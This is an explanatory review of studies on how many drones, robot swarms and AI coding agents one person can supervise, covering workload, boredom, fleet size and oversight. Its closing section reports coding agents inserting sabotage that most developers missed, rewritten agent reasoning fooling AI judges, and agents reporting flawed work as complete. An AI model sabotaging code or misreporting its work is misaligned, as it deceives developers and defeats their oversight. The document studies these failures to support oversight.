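An operator might judge a plan better if the software explained it. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, using a planning program that offered two plans for each mission and recommended one. Participants chose a plan and sent orders to a mixed team of vehicles.

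Each participant used three displays, for eight missions each. The simplest showed only the plans. A fuller one added the program's reasons, and the fullest also added the outcomes it predicted and how uncertain they were. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because the program lacked information that the participant had, such as a message about what the commander wanted. Someone who always accepted the recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time.

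People made better choices when they saw more information. They also trusted the program more and found it easier to use, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. The better choices are stronger evidence of success than the added trust, because people could trust the program more and still accept its bad plans.

The experiment's design probably made the explanations especially useful. If the program chose a boat because it was fastest, and the commander had just asked for a quiet approach, the operator could tell from the stated reason that the program hadn't accounted for the request. Explanations would help less with errors the operator has no information about, such as a wrong fuel estimate. The experiment also can't separate the effects of showing uncertainty and showing expected outcomes, because the fullest display added both.

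Later experiments have had mixed results. In two US Army studies, people guided a convoy while a program suggested changes to its route. In the first, seeing the program's reasons reduced complacency, the tendency to accept its suggestions without checking. But when the researchers added information that left the situation ambiguous, complacency rose again and performance fell. In the second study, people had more information about their surroundings. Seeing the program's reasons had little effect on their complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more.

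These studies suggest that an explanation is useful when the operator can check it quickly. Even short explanations can take up much of the operator's time when there are many aircraft to supervise. If each of ten aircraft proposes a plan every five minutes and the operator spends 15 seconds reading each explanation, reading alone takes up half of the operator's time.

### Too little to do

If automation works well enough, the operator may have almost nothing to do. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues studied this with the OPS-USERS simulation in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). In four-hour sessions, the scheduler needed the operator's input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. At 30-minute intervals, the operator had about eight required inputs per session. If each took 30 seconds, they would occupy the operator for less than 2% of the session.

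The researchers distinguished three states of attention: directed, when participants concentrated on the task; divided, when they also did something else; and distracted. Participants were distracted for almost half the time on average, and their ability to concentrate declined during the session. Even so, they generally reacted faster to events as time went on, perhaps because practice made up for some of the lost attention.

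The best performer was attentive for most of the session. The second-best scored only 1% lower but was distracted for almost a third of it, regularly returning to the task for long enough to give the scheduler the help it needed. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

A person can therefore do well without watching the screen constantly, but this result applies to a mission in which an operator who checks in regularly can catch up. If an engine starts to overheat just after a check, the operator may not find out until the next one, so a switching strategy that lowers the score by 1% in one mission could lead to the loss of an aircraft in another.

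Hart, in *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, studied how people coped with the boredom, apparently in the same experiment. Less vigilant people performed worse overall, though some managed their distraction well. Distraction is therefore harmful on average, and copying the second-best performer's habits might not work for everyone.

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes a disagreement among researchers over whether boredom comes from automation or from dull experiments. Hancock blames the usual laboratory displays, which bore people and give them little control. Warm and colleagues argue that automation itself turns operators into monitors, so their attention will decline however good the display is.

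Wohleber and colleagues tested 131 people in an undemanding two-hour simulation with several aircraft. On the harder of two surveillance tasks, people relied less on the automation over time and became less accurate, especially when the automation was less reliable. This supports the view that attention can decline even when people have to switch among several jobs. A 15-minute experiment may therefore underestimate the harm that unreliable automation does in the second hour.

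Alerts can regain a distracted operator's attention. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), each participant completed one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted much of the time, but not for those who could concentrate for long periods. An attentive operator gains nothing from an alert about something they are already watching, and has to stop to deal with it. Software could send alerts only when it detects distraction, but it would have to distinguish a distracted operator from one who is quietly watching.

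Another remedy is to give each person more aircraft. When Porat and colleagues had two operators share two aircraft, the operators found the mission calm to the point of boredom. Single operators with two aircraft found it challenging but not overwhelming. In a highly automated fleet, though, a few extra aircraft would make little difference. If each one needs 30 seconds of attention after every 30 minutes of flying alone, it adds only 1.6% to utilization:

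utilization per aircraft = 30 ÷ (1,800 + 30) = 0.016

An operator would need about 42 of these aircraft to reach the 70% ceiling. But with that many, the operator would have little spare time when one developed a fault that took ten minutes to resolve.

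## Do the limits hold for fleets of dozens or a hundred aircraft?

Most experiments that looked for a limit put it between two and twelve vehicles per person. *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a US defence reference paper, gives similar limits of 16 craft for an operator who only picks destinations, 7 for moderately complex piloting or missions, and 4 for a complex mixed group. Its main reason is that nobody has shown that a person can keep a complete mental picture of more than about 16 objects at once.

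In recent studies, one person supervised dozens of aircraft or more than 100 robots. These operators didn't need a complete mental picture of every vehicle, because they gave orders to groups or watched for events that affected the whole fleet.

### A swarm of more than 100 robots

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested robot swarms in mock towns that the US military uses for training, as part of a program called OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One person at a time, called the swarm commander, sent small flying and ground robots to find and secure a high-value target. The robots looked for printed tags that stood for clues, civilians, enemies and explosives. Some of the enemies and explosives could disable a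 robot by radio.

The commander wore a virtual reality headset and worked with a three-dimensional model of the town. The team had prepared a plan in several phases, and the commander started each one when conditions seemed right. The commander could also order a "tactic" at any time, such as surveying the outside of a building, and the software picked nearby robots with the right cameras. The robots planned their own routes and could replace one another when batteries ran low. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

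If 100 robots are carrying out ten tactics, the commander has ten jobs to follow, which is much closer to the older limits than 100 would be.

Many of the robots were also simulated. On the main days of data collection, the team used between 81 and 93 physical robots and added 30 to 125 simulated ones, which the commander directed in the same way. The largest physical swarm, with 140 robots, came later, during a shift that two commanders worked together. Simulated robots probably caused fewer surprises than physical ones, which were exposed to power lines, bad weather and lost radio contact.

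*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another system at the same exercise. The system's developers wanted to find out whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

### How often the commander was overloaded

The researchers measured the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these measurements into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, and counted 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% reached that level, which is about 32 minutes of overload in 17 hours. According to Adams, the commanders became overloaded frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time", and still completed their missions.

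The 3.2% figure is inexact because some of the data behind it were estimated. The eye tracker didn't fit under the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a computer model of a different job. An average can't show the moments when a commander had too much to look at, so the true share of overload may have been higher. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values around the average.

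The commanders also rated their workload about every ten minutes. In the first four shifts with ratings, when rain kept the team in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots, the average ratings ranged from 22 to 32 out of 100. In the next three shifts, at the training site, the averages ranged from 35 to 37.

Only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Other team members watched for safety problems, swapped batteries and ran the software that passed on orders, while the experimenter relayed messages to the commander. The exercise is good evidence that an expert can command a swarm of this size when a team keeps it running.

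The study provides less evidence about how workload depends on the number of robots, because the mission, the weather and the mix of robots changed from shift to shift, and the researchers didn't repeat the same mission with a smaller swarm.

### Six pilots and Wing's delivery drones

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) compared fleets of different sizes in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (PIC stands for "pilot in command"). Six pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company, used the company's own interface and simulator to supervise deliveries in a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions on the same day, first with a small fleet and then with a large one. The researchers also varied the number of nests, the sites where the aircraft take off and land.

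| | Small fleet, 10 nests | Small fleet, 24 nests | Large fleet, 24 nests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Aircraft available | 120 | 446 | 446 |
| Average number in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload estimated from sensors, out of 100 | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload rated by pilots, out of 100 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The average of 76 aircraft in flight combines about 90 during the first week and 62 during the second. The researchers couldn't find out why the two weeks differed.

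Each session had six ten-minute periods, three of which were routine. In another period, one crewed aircraft came near the delivery area, and in another, two did. The pilots had to track these aircraft and pause deliveries if one came too low and too close, although the researchers designed the encounters so that no pause would be necessary. In the last period, the weather report changed to strong winds or low cloud, and the pilots were supposed to pause deliveries for the rest of the session.

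The researchers estimated workload from sensors much as in the OFFSET study, this time with an eye tracker. They again counted scores of 60 or more as overload and scores below 20 as too little work. Average scores stayed near 29 with both fleet sizes.

### Why 76 aircraft were hardly more work than 30

Wing's software assigned the orders, and the aircraft made the deliveries by themselves. The pilots could intervene only by pausing all new departures or ordering aircraft to land immediately. The study left out orders to land because they are very rare, and pausing departures takes no more effort with 76 aircraft than with 30.

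The eye-tracking data help explain the result. Of the time the pilots spent looking at their four displays, 71% was on the one showing crewed aircraft and 24% was on Wing's own interface. They also made 72% of their interactions with the crewed-aircraft display, mostly to look up details of a particular aircraft. The number of crewed aircraft over Dallas doesn't depend on how many drones Wing has in the air, so most of the pilots' work stayed the same when the fleet grew.

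Reading about the drones didn't increase either. The pilots averaged 263 interactions in the small-fleet session and 206 in the large-fleet session. Some of this drop probably came from practice, since they consulted the manual and asked questions much less often the second time.

### The model that predicted overload

Adams and colleagues also predicted the pilots' workload with IMPRINT Pro, a program that models how people carry out tasks. The program normally adds the same workload for each aircraft, so 76 aircraft would be 76 times as much work to monitor as one. The researchers considered this unrealistic for such automated aircraft and used a logarithm instead:

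w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here, w is the workload of monitoring the fleet, a is the workload of monitoring one aircraft, n is the number of aircraft, and r controls how quickly workload grows. The natural logarithm of 1 is 0, so the workload for one aircraft is a. The logarithm reflects the idea that people can scan a group more efficiently than they can check each aircraft separately.

The researchers set r to 0.5. With 29 aircraft, the average for the two small fleets, and then with 76, the formula gives:

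w = a × (1 + 0.5 × 3.37) = 2.68a

w = a × (1 + 0.5 × 4.33) = 3.17a

The larger fleet has 162% more aircraft but only 18% more monitoring workload. Each doubling of the fleet adds about 0.35a to that workload, whether from one aircraft to two or from 50 to 100.

The full model also included the crewed aircraft, the weather and the questions pilots had to answer. It predicted an average workload of 77.8 with the small fleets and 91.8 with the large one, both well into overload. The estimate from the sensors was about 29 for both. The prediction was furthest off for the period with two crewed aircraft, because the model treated them as two separate jobs. For that period with the large fleet, the model predicted 119, while the estimate from the sensors was 27.

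Adams and colleagues blame the program's limitations and the lack of good models of this kind of work. They had also chosen r based on earlier projects, including OFFSET, rather than measuring it with Wing's pilots. Another likely reason is that the formula describes someone scanning the drones, while these pilots mostly watched other aircraft. If the operator hardly looks at individual drones, even slow growth with n is too much.

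The gap between 92 and 29 shouldn't be taken too literally, since the model and the sensors may not use quite the same scale. A more informative result is that the model predicted a difference between the fleets, while the sensors measured almost none.

### Does the study debunk the older theory?

Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse. They trace this theory to research on ground robots in the early 2010s. Their study improves on most of that research by using working pilots, hour-long sessions and the software the pilots use in their jobs. It is good evidence against a fixed limit on the number of aircraft that doesn't account for how much help each one needs.

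However, the older fan-out formulas set no such limit and allow a very large fleet if each vehicle rarely needs attention. The Wing study fits that prediction, but because of its design, it doesn't show how well the pilots would cope if the aircraft needed more attention.

The large fleet always came second, so practice could have hidden an increase in workload caused by the larger fleet. Many pilots said that their workload was higher at the start because they didn't know what to expect. In the sessions with small fleets, estimated workload fell from 32 and 34 in the first routine period to about 25 in the last. If half the pilots had started with the large fleet, the researchers could have separated the effects of practice and fleet size.

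The study also had only six pilots. The researchers calculated that this gave them an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but they could easily have missed a smaller one. They did find one slight but reliable increase in workload with the large fleet, when two crewed aircraft were nearby, mainly in the later minutes. The report's summary nevertheless states that there were no significant differences in overall workload. The pilots were still far from overloaded, but the increase appeared when they had more than one thing to track, which is when a large fleet would be most likely to cause trouble.

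The high scores for situation awareness are weak evidence too. In each ten-minute period, the pilots answered the same three questions. For the first, they named the aircraft that seemed most erratic, and when no encounter was under way, the researchers accepted any crewed aircraft on the display. For the other two, they said whether they expected to change the system's status in the next few minutes, and whether they expected its operability to change in that time. The right answer to both was almost always "no", so a pilot could score well without paying much attention.

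The weather change was a better test, and the pilots did worse on it. In the small-fleet sessions, four of the six had not paused deliveries when they answered a question roughly two minutes after the weather report changed. Three still hadn't paused them more than three minutes later. In that period, the six pilots wrongly answered seven of twelve questions about what would happen next, although the overall score was 92.6%.

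The size of the fleet can't explain these mistakes, because the pilots made fewer of them with 76 aircraft. By then they had seen one weather change and knew what to look for. The display probably contributed, since the new weather appeared as a short line of coded text without an alarm. A missed warning matters more in a large fleet, because every aircraft keeps flying in the bad weather.

Finally, none of the drones failed. Suppose each of 76 aircraft needs help once in every 50 hours of flying, and each problem takes five minutes to resolve:

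76 ÷ 50 = 1.5 problems an hour, or about 8 minutes of work

If each aircraft needs help every five hours instead:

76 ÷ 5 = 15 problems an hour, or 76 minutes of work

One person can easily supervise the first fleet but cannot supervise the second, although both have the same number of aircraft. The Wing study measured only the part of the job that does not grow with the fleet.

Wing supplied the pilots, the simulator and some of the staff who ran the sessions, and it has a commercial interest in having each pilot supervise more aircraft. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is another reason to have an independent group repeat them.

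Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to look for conditions that do affect pilots, such as a larger area, more aircraft in the same area, or more varied geography. No results from that phase seem to have appeared yet.

### When drones need frequent help

Supervision is very different when drones do need help, as in the building inspections that Xu and colleagues simulated for FleetScape. At their rates of 0.4 GPS losses per drone in each session and 38 seconds of manual control per loss, this one problem would take up the following share of a pilot's time:

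| Drones | GPS losses in seven minutes | Time needed | Share of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 76 s | 18% |
| 10 | 4 | 152 s | 36% |
| 15 | 6 | 228 s | 54% |
| 76 | 30 | 1,158 s | 276% |

The last row applies the same rate to a fleet the size of Wing's. One person couldn't supervise 76 of these inspection drones, however good the display. The pilots also had other jobs, so the real demands were higher.

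The pilots' average workload rating rose from 4.2 out of 10 with five drones to 5.8 with ten and 6.3 with fifteen. With five drones, they had time to improve routes and finish small buildings first, but with fifteen they tended to leave the drones on autopilot and respond to alerts. One pilot instead set extra waypoints before take-off, hoping to prevent trouble later.

Knowledge of the mission held up better than knowledge of individual drones. When the simulation paused, pilots' scores for naming the buildings where drones were working rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with fifteen. The rise may be partly because the question got easier. There were only five buildings, so with fifteen drones, "all of them" was more likely to be close to the right answer. But pilots' scores for saying how many buildings had a finished surface fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

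Most of the professional pilots thought five drones was realistic for actual flights. One called ten "pushing it" and would supervise fifteen only in a simulator. Some of the amateurs preferred fifteen because they could cover more of the buildings. The professionals may have been thinking about their responsibility for a crash, and a simulator can't fully reproduce that responsibility.

### When several drones need new routes at once

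Delivery drones can also need a person's help when part of their airspace closes. *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022) reports how pilots coped with such closures in what appears to be NASA's San Diego simulation.

When the software suggested new routes, the pilots responded faster, chose more efficient routes and reported significantly lower workload than when they worked out the routes themselves. But the suggestions did not significantly affect how often the drones stayed out of the closed airspace, because the pilots nearly always kept them out anyway. Responding faster would probably matter more with a larger fleet, where the last drone in the queue might reach the closed area before its pilot got to it.

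The pilots couldn't enter the laboratory because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so they gave instructions to a researcher, who operated the controls. This may have exaggerated how much time the software saved, because a pilot can accept a suggested route in a few words, but describing a new one takes longer than drawing it with a mouse.

### When the fleet suddenly grows

The number of aircraft can change during a shift, for example when a pilot takes over a colleague's fleet. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied such changes online with 34 participants, who watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and they had to report its colour and rate their workload.

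Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the number rose by eight, people were less accurate than when they had already been watching a swarm of the new size, and when it fell by eight, they were more accurate.

Workload ratings followed a different pattern. After a small decrease, people tended to rate their workload higher than when the number had stayed the same, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over. After a small increase, they rated it the same or lower. These differences disappeared with larger changes. Hunt and colleagues' interpretation is that a large change acts as a shock that resets the person's sense of workload, although they had predicted that larger changes would affect the ratings more.

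The evidence is tentative because the participants weren't pilots, the clips were very short, and in a real system software would usually report a missing drone. Still, accuracy after a sudden increase in the number of drones is relevant to the Wing study, where the large fleet was still growing when the pilots started. An operator who suddenly receives 40 extra aircraft during a shift change or an emergency might do worse than one whose fleet has grown gradually to the same size.

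### Is communication more important than fleet size?

Adams presented the Wing results to the m:N Working Group in July 2025. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that Adams compared three kinds of operation and concluded that communication requirements affected pilots' workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did. Adams also listed the operator's role, the complexity of the surroundings and the size of the area as important factors. The summary attributes these views to Adams and doesn't present them as conclusions of the whole group.

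The idea is plausible because a pilot who has to coordinate with ground staff, air traffic control and emergency services can't easily watch the displays during each conversation. If a pilot gets ten calls an hour and each takes two minutes, the calls take up a third of the pilot's time, even with only five aircraft.

However, the Wing study provides little evidence for this idea. The pilots didn't have to talk to staff at the nests, as they do in their normal work. They had a chat window to monitor but looked at it for a total of only about a minute in nearly 11 hours of recorded eye movements. To test the idea, researchers would have to vary the amount of communication and the fleet one at a time.

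The research also has many other gaps. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds a group of universities called ASSURE, whose A26 project examined what one person needs to fly several drones safely. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components* describes a review of about 100 papers. Most of the earlier studies dealt with surveillance, reconnaissance or searching for targets. The team found very little on how the operator's work changes between take-off, flight, landing and handling on the ground. It also listed training, the minimum crew, climate and the reliability of communications among subjects that needed more research.

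The team planned to model independent jobs such as package deliveries and then run a small delivery experiment on a university campus. Independent deliveries are a sensible place to start, because one late aircraft doesn't delay the others. But a limit found for deliveries may be much too high for aircraft that have to work together.

Adams is an author of the OFFSET and Wing studies and the contact for the A26 project, so much of the evidence for very large fleets comes from one researcher and various partners. The Wing study's workload model also used assumptions from the other two projects. Confirmation by a separate team would add more than another study using the same methods.

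### What the rules allow

In the United States, the main rules for small commercial drones are in Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations. Section 107.35 forbids one person from acting as pilot in command of more than one drone at a time. The rule applies no matter how much of the flying the software does, so a pilot in command of two highly automated delivery drones at once breaks it.

Section 107.205 lists this rule as one the FAA can waive if an applicant shows that the operation would be safe under the conditions of the waiver. Drone light show companies use such waivers to fly large numbers of drones with one pilot. These shows are a special case because the drones follow a rehearsed program over an area the organizers can keep clear.

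A waiver under Part 107 can't cover paid deliveries beyond the pilot's sight. Companies that make them need an air carrier certificate, and the FAA sets conditions for each company. The settings in the Wing simulator don't show how many aircraft Wing's pilots may supervise in practice. For the large fleet, the researchers set the software's limit at 200 aircraft per pilot to get between 80 and 100 into the air. They note that the simulated operation had more aircraft and covered a larger area than the pilots' usual work.

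The FAA has proposed rules, called Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual range. The rules would give much of the responsibility for safety to the operating company, and a "flight coordinator" would oversee the flights and step in when necessary. The coordinator's job would be much more like that of Wing's pilots than like steering a drone with a stick.

If regulators approve large fleets based on routine flights, they will also need evidence of how well a coordinator copes when several aircraft need help at once. As of 3 December 2026, Part 108 was still under federal review, so the one-aircraft rule and its waivers remained in force.

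## What do the results say about one person supervising many AI agents?

An AI agent, in the sense used here, is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests, until it finishes or needs a person. A developer with four agents has much the same job as an operator with four aircraft, and the same quantities describe both:

| Quantity | With an aircraft | With an AI agent |
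|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | It follows its route | It works usefully alone |
| Interaction time | The operator works out what it needs and gives an order | The developer reads and checks its output and writes the next instruction |
| Wait time | It circles because the operator is busy or hasn't noticed it | It sits idle with a question or a finished job, or builds on an error nobody has noticed |

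The error in the last row is worse than an ordinary wait, which only delays progress, as when an aircraft circles. An agent that builds on a mistake may produce an hour of work that someone later has to throw away.

### An example with six agents

Suppose each agent runs for 30 minutes and then stops while the developer spends six minutes reviewing its work. The basic formula gives a fan-out of six:

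FO = 30 ÷ 6 + 1 = 6

At any moment, five agents are working and the developer is reviewing the sixth. Each agent takes up a sixth of the developer's time, so the 70% ceiling on utilization would allow four agents. If run lengths and review times vary randomly, the queueing model used earlier for aircraft gives an average wait of about four minutes with four agents and eight and a half minutes with six.

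Suppose each agent misreads its instructions after ten minutes, with no visible sign of the error. It runs for another 20 minutes, but its activity time is still ten minutes because that measure counts only effective progress. Dividing ten minutes by the six minutes of interaction time gives a fan-out of 1.7, although the screen still shows five busy agents.

The developer can also save time by checking less. Suppose they spend five of the six minutes on checking and one on the next instruction. One run in five contains a mistake, and the developer finds it only if they read that part of the output.

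| Share of output checked | Interaction time | Fan-out | Runs reviewed per hour | Mistakes missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 min | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Half | 3.5 min | 9.6 | 17 | 1.7 |
| A fifth | 2 min | 16 | 30 | 4.8 |

An experimenter who counted only active agents or finished runs would rate the least careful reviewer as the most capable. Skipping the check saves five minutes per run but lets through one mistake in every five runs, so it saves time overall only if a missed mistake takes less than 25 extra minutes to fix later. That may be true of a misplaced chart label, but probably not of a bug that corrupts customer records.

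Checking everything can take a long time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. On average, each instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. That would take about ten minutes to read at 238 words a minute, an estimate of adult reading speed cited by Long and colleagues. Users who seemed to be experts got more work out of each instruction but also had more to check, about 3,200 words, or more than 13 minutes of reading. Much of this text may not need reading, but a developer can't always tell which parts matter without looking.

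### How long agents run and how many people run at once

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

A typical run was therefore shorter than the 107 seconds that an operator could leave an aircraft alone in the RESCHU simulator. If a 45-second run needs 30 seconds of reading, the fan-out is only 2.5. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) is about these brief, unpredictable waits, and argues that most tools for overseeing agents assume the user has time for deliberate inspection.

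Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Each week, more than 10% of users at some point managed three or more agents at once. Vaughan (2026) and Buteau, who summarize the paper, give figures for the week ending 11 June 2026. About 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organizations never ran two agents at the same time, but just 10.7% of OpenAI staff ran only one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more.

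Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the same month, with more than 60% of users running several tasks at once at some point during the day. A share measured over a week should be at least as high as one measured over a day, so the two sources probably define users or simultaneous tasks differently.

OpenAI's heaviest internal users, at the 99th percentile, reached 71 hours of agent work in one day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, caution that its staff are unusual because they know the models well and have no limits on how much they use them.

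None of these figures measures fan-out, because an agent can be running without doing anything useful. The Next Web pointed out that the paper has no data on whether agents improved the quality of the work or reduced the total time it took.

The research group Epoch AI studied the finished work of 41 core contributors to the public code for Codex. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the days when a contributor was active, that day's work would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. AI models made these estimates, and Epoch AI treats them as an upper limit on the time saved. Still, someone who adds that much code in a day has probably not checked it as closely as code they wrote themselves.

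### The ParallelPilot experiment

The best controlled evidence comes from Long and colleagues, who interviewed developers and then built ParallelPilot, a program that runs alongside ordinary coding tools. It warns the developer before work starts if two tasks would change the same file, keeps a summary of each agent's work, and shows all the agents on a dashboard. An agent's card blinks when the agent needs an answer.

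Sixteen developers from one company each worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one without. They had 20 minutes per app to complete six programming tasks, called tickets, by directing agents. The researchers varied which condition came first, so practice is unlikely to explain the results. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
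| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

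The first five differences were statistically significant. The sixth was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and the last two could easily be due to chance. Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot. The true gain may be larger than this, because 14 of the 16 developers finished all six tickets with it and had nothing left to do.

Knowledge of overall progress improved more than knowledge of individual agents. The FleetScape drone pilots showed a similar pattern as their fleets grew.

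The study had only 16 participants, so it could have missed a moderate improvement in control. The result is still plausible, because a dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but the developer has to read the code to judge whether a running agent has chosen a good approach.

Some participants felt they knew the code less well when they used ParallelPilot. Two explained that checking each session by hand had refreshed their memory of what the agent was doing. Another said they were "not thinking as hard". People in the RESCU experiments also needed longer to catch up with a robot when software had chosen it for them. But the evidence about familiarity comes from interviews, and the researchers didn't test how well anyone understood the code.

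The experiment also left out most of the checking, since participants didn't have to review code or combine the agents' changes. Those tasks take up most of the interaction time in the six-agent example. Participants also had little chance to forget what an agent was doing in twenty minutes. The study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that better planning and alerts help people run about one more agent on short tasks. It can't separate the benefit of the alerts from that of the planning screen, because everyone got both.

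### Where the comparison with aircraft works

Developers can read only one agent's work closely at a time. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people, all of whom said that coordinating and monitoring agents created extra work. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, even though these signals needed an immediate response. One developer sometimes missed alerts while absorbed in another session, as drone pilots did while inspecting a target.

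Switching between sessions also causes problems. One developer came back to a session unable to remember or find what they had told the agent to do. Seven of the 14 developers kept written logs of their agents' work, which serve the same purpose as the displays that help drone operators catch up after an interruption.

The fan-out formulas assume that vehicles are independent, but developers have to plan carefully to keep their agents independent. Eleven of the 14 developers divided the work so that agents wouldn't change each other's output. One who let the tasks overlap found that reconciling the changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. A sixth agent can therefore slow a project down even if the developer has six minutes to spare for it.

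Developers also face the choice between management by consent and management by exception. By default, Claude Code waits for approval before each action. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users might instead interrupt more because they attempt harder work, which gives them more to correct. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* uses "management by exception" for the next stage, in which software hands out work to several agents and the person deals only with failures.

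In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) directly compare supervising AI agents with supervising vehicles or robots. They cite one of Crandall and Cummings' 2007 papers among the evidence that supervision gets worse when one person monitors many vehicles or robots under time pressure. They argue that agents make the problem harder because their behaviour can change as they accumulate memory and they can delegate work to other agents. They base this argument on earlier research. They didn't test anyone supervising agents, and they leave the assessment of supervision to future work.

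### Where the comparison breaks down

An aircraft has to keep flying and using fuel while it waits for its operator, but most software agents can stop without losing anything except time. A long queue of waiting agents still delays the work and wastes computing time. Agents often stop by themselves. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

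However, an agent can stop and wait only if something tells it to. It may carry on without detecting that it has misunderstood the task, and some actions can't be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, an AI model with limited information judged 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is one action in 125, and several agents supervised by one person could take 125 actions quickly.

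Agents' tasks also vary much more than a typical drone's. The longest Claude Code runs lasted about 60 times as long as the median run, and the work included fixing code, operating software, analyzing data and writing documents. An average neglect time is a poor summary of such varied work. Someone might comfortably run 20 agents on small, separate bugs, as one interviewee described doing, but struggle with two that are redesigning the same program. A limit such as "five agents per person" therefore needs to specify the kind of work, even more than a limit on drones does.

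The most worrying difference is that an agent's failure can look like success. An overheating engine shows up on a gauge, but an agent that misunderstands a request may still produce tidy code and report that the job is complete. Long and colleagues cite a study in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted sabotage. In the study, 94% of the developers failed to detect the sabotage, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor explicitly warned them. Deliberate sabotage with a plausible cover story is harder to spot than most accidental errors, so these figures may exaggerate how often people miss such errors, although the warnings should have made the sabotage easier to find.

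Other software can do some of the checking. A program can run thousands of tests on an agent's code while the developer works on something else, which shortens the interaction time. A second AI model can also review the work, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. If an agent makes a mistake in 20% of its runs, a reviewer that misses one mistake in ten would let through mistakes in 2% of runs. If the reviewer misses half of them because it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, it would let through mistakes in 10% of runs.

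Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no AI judge performed well on every kind of task, and a study in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the judges' rate of wrongly approving the work by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that AI judges are better suited to deciding what a person should look at than to certifying that work is sound. A developer who relies on an AI judge has the same problem as a pilot with an imperfect alarm.

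Public documents also often don't make clear which checks existing systems have. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, but only six clearly showed points where someone could stop the agent, four showed independent checking, and two showed ways to recover from a mistake. Companies may have controls they don't describe, so these counts apply only to public documentation. But a buyer would need to know which controls a system has to work out how many agents one employee can supervise.

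### Treating attention as a limited supply

Several papers from 2026 assume that a person can't check everything and discuss what deserves attention. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that a person might supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds. Foster proposes rules for when an agent should stop and ask, balancing the burden of an interruption against the risk of letting the agent continue. The paper has no data on how well such rules would work.

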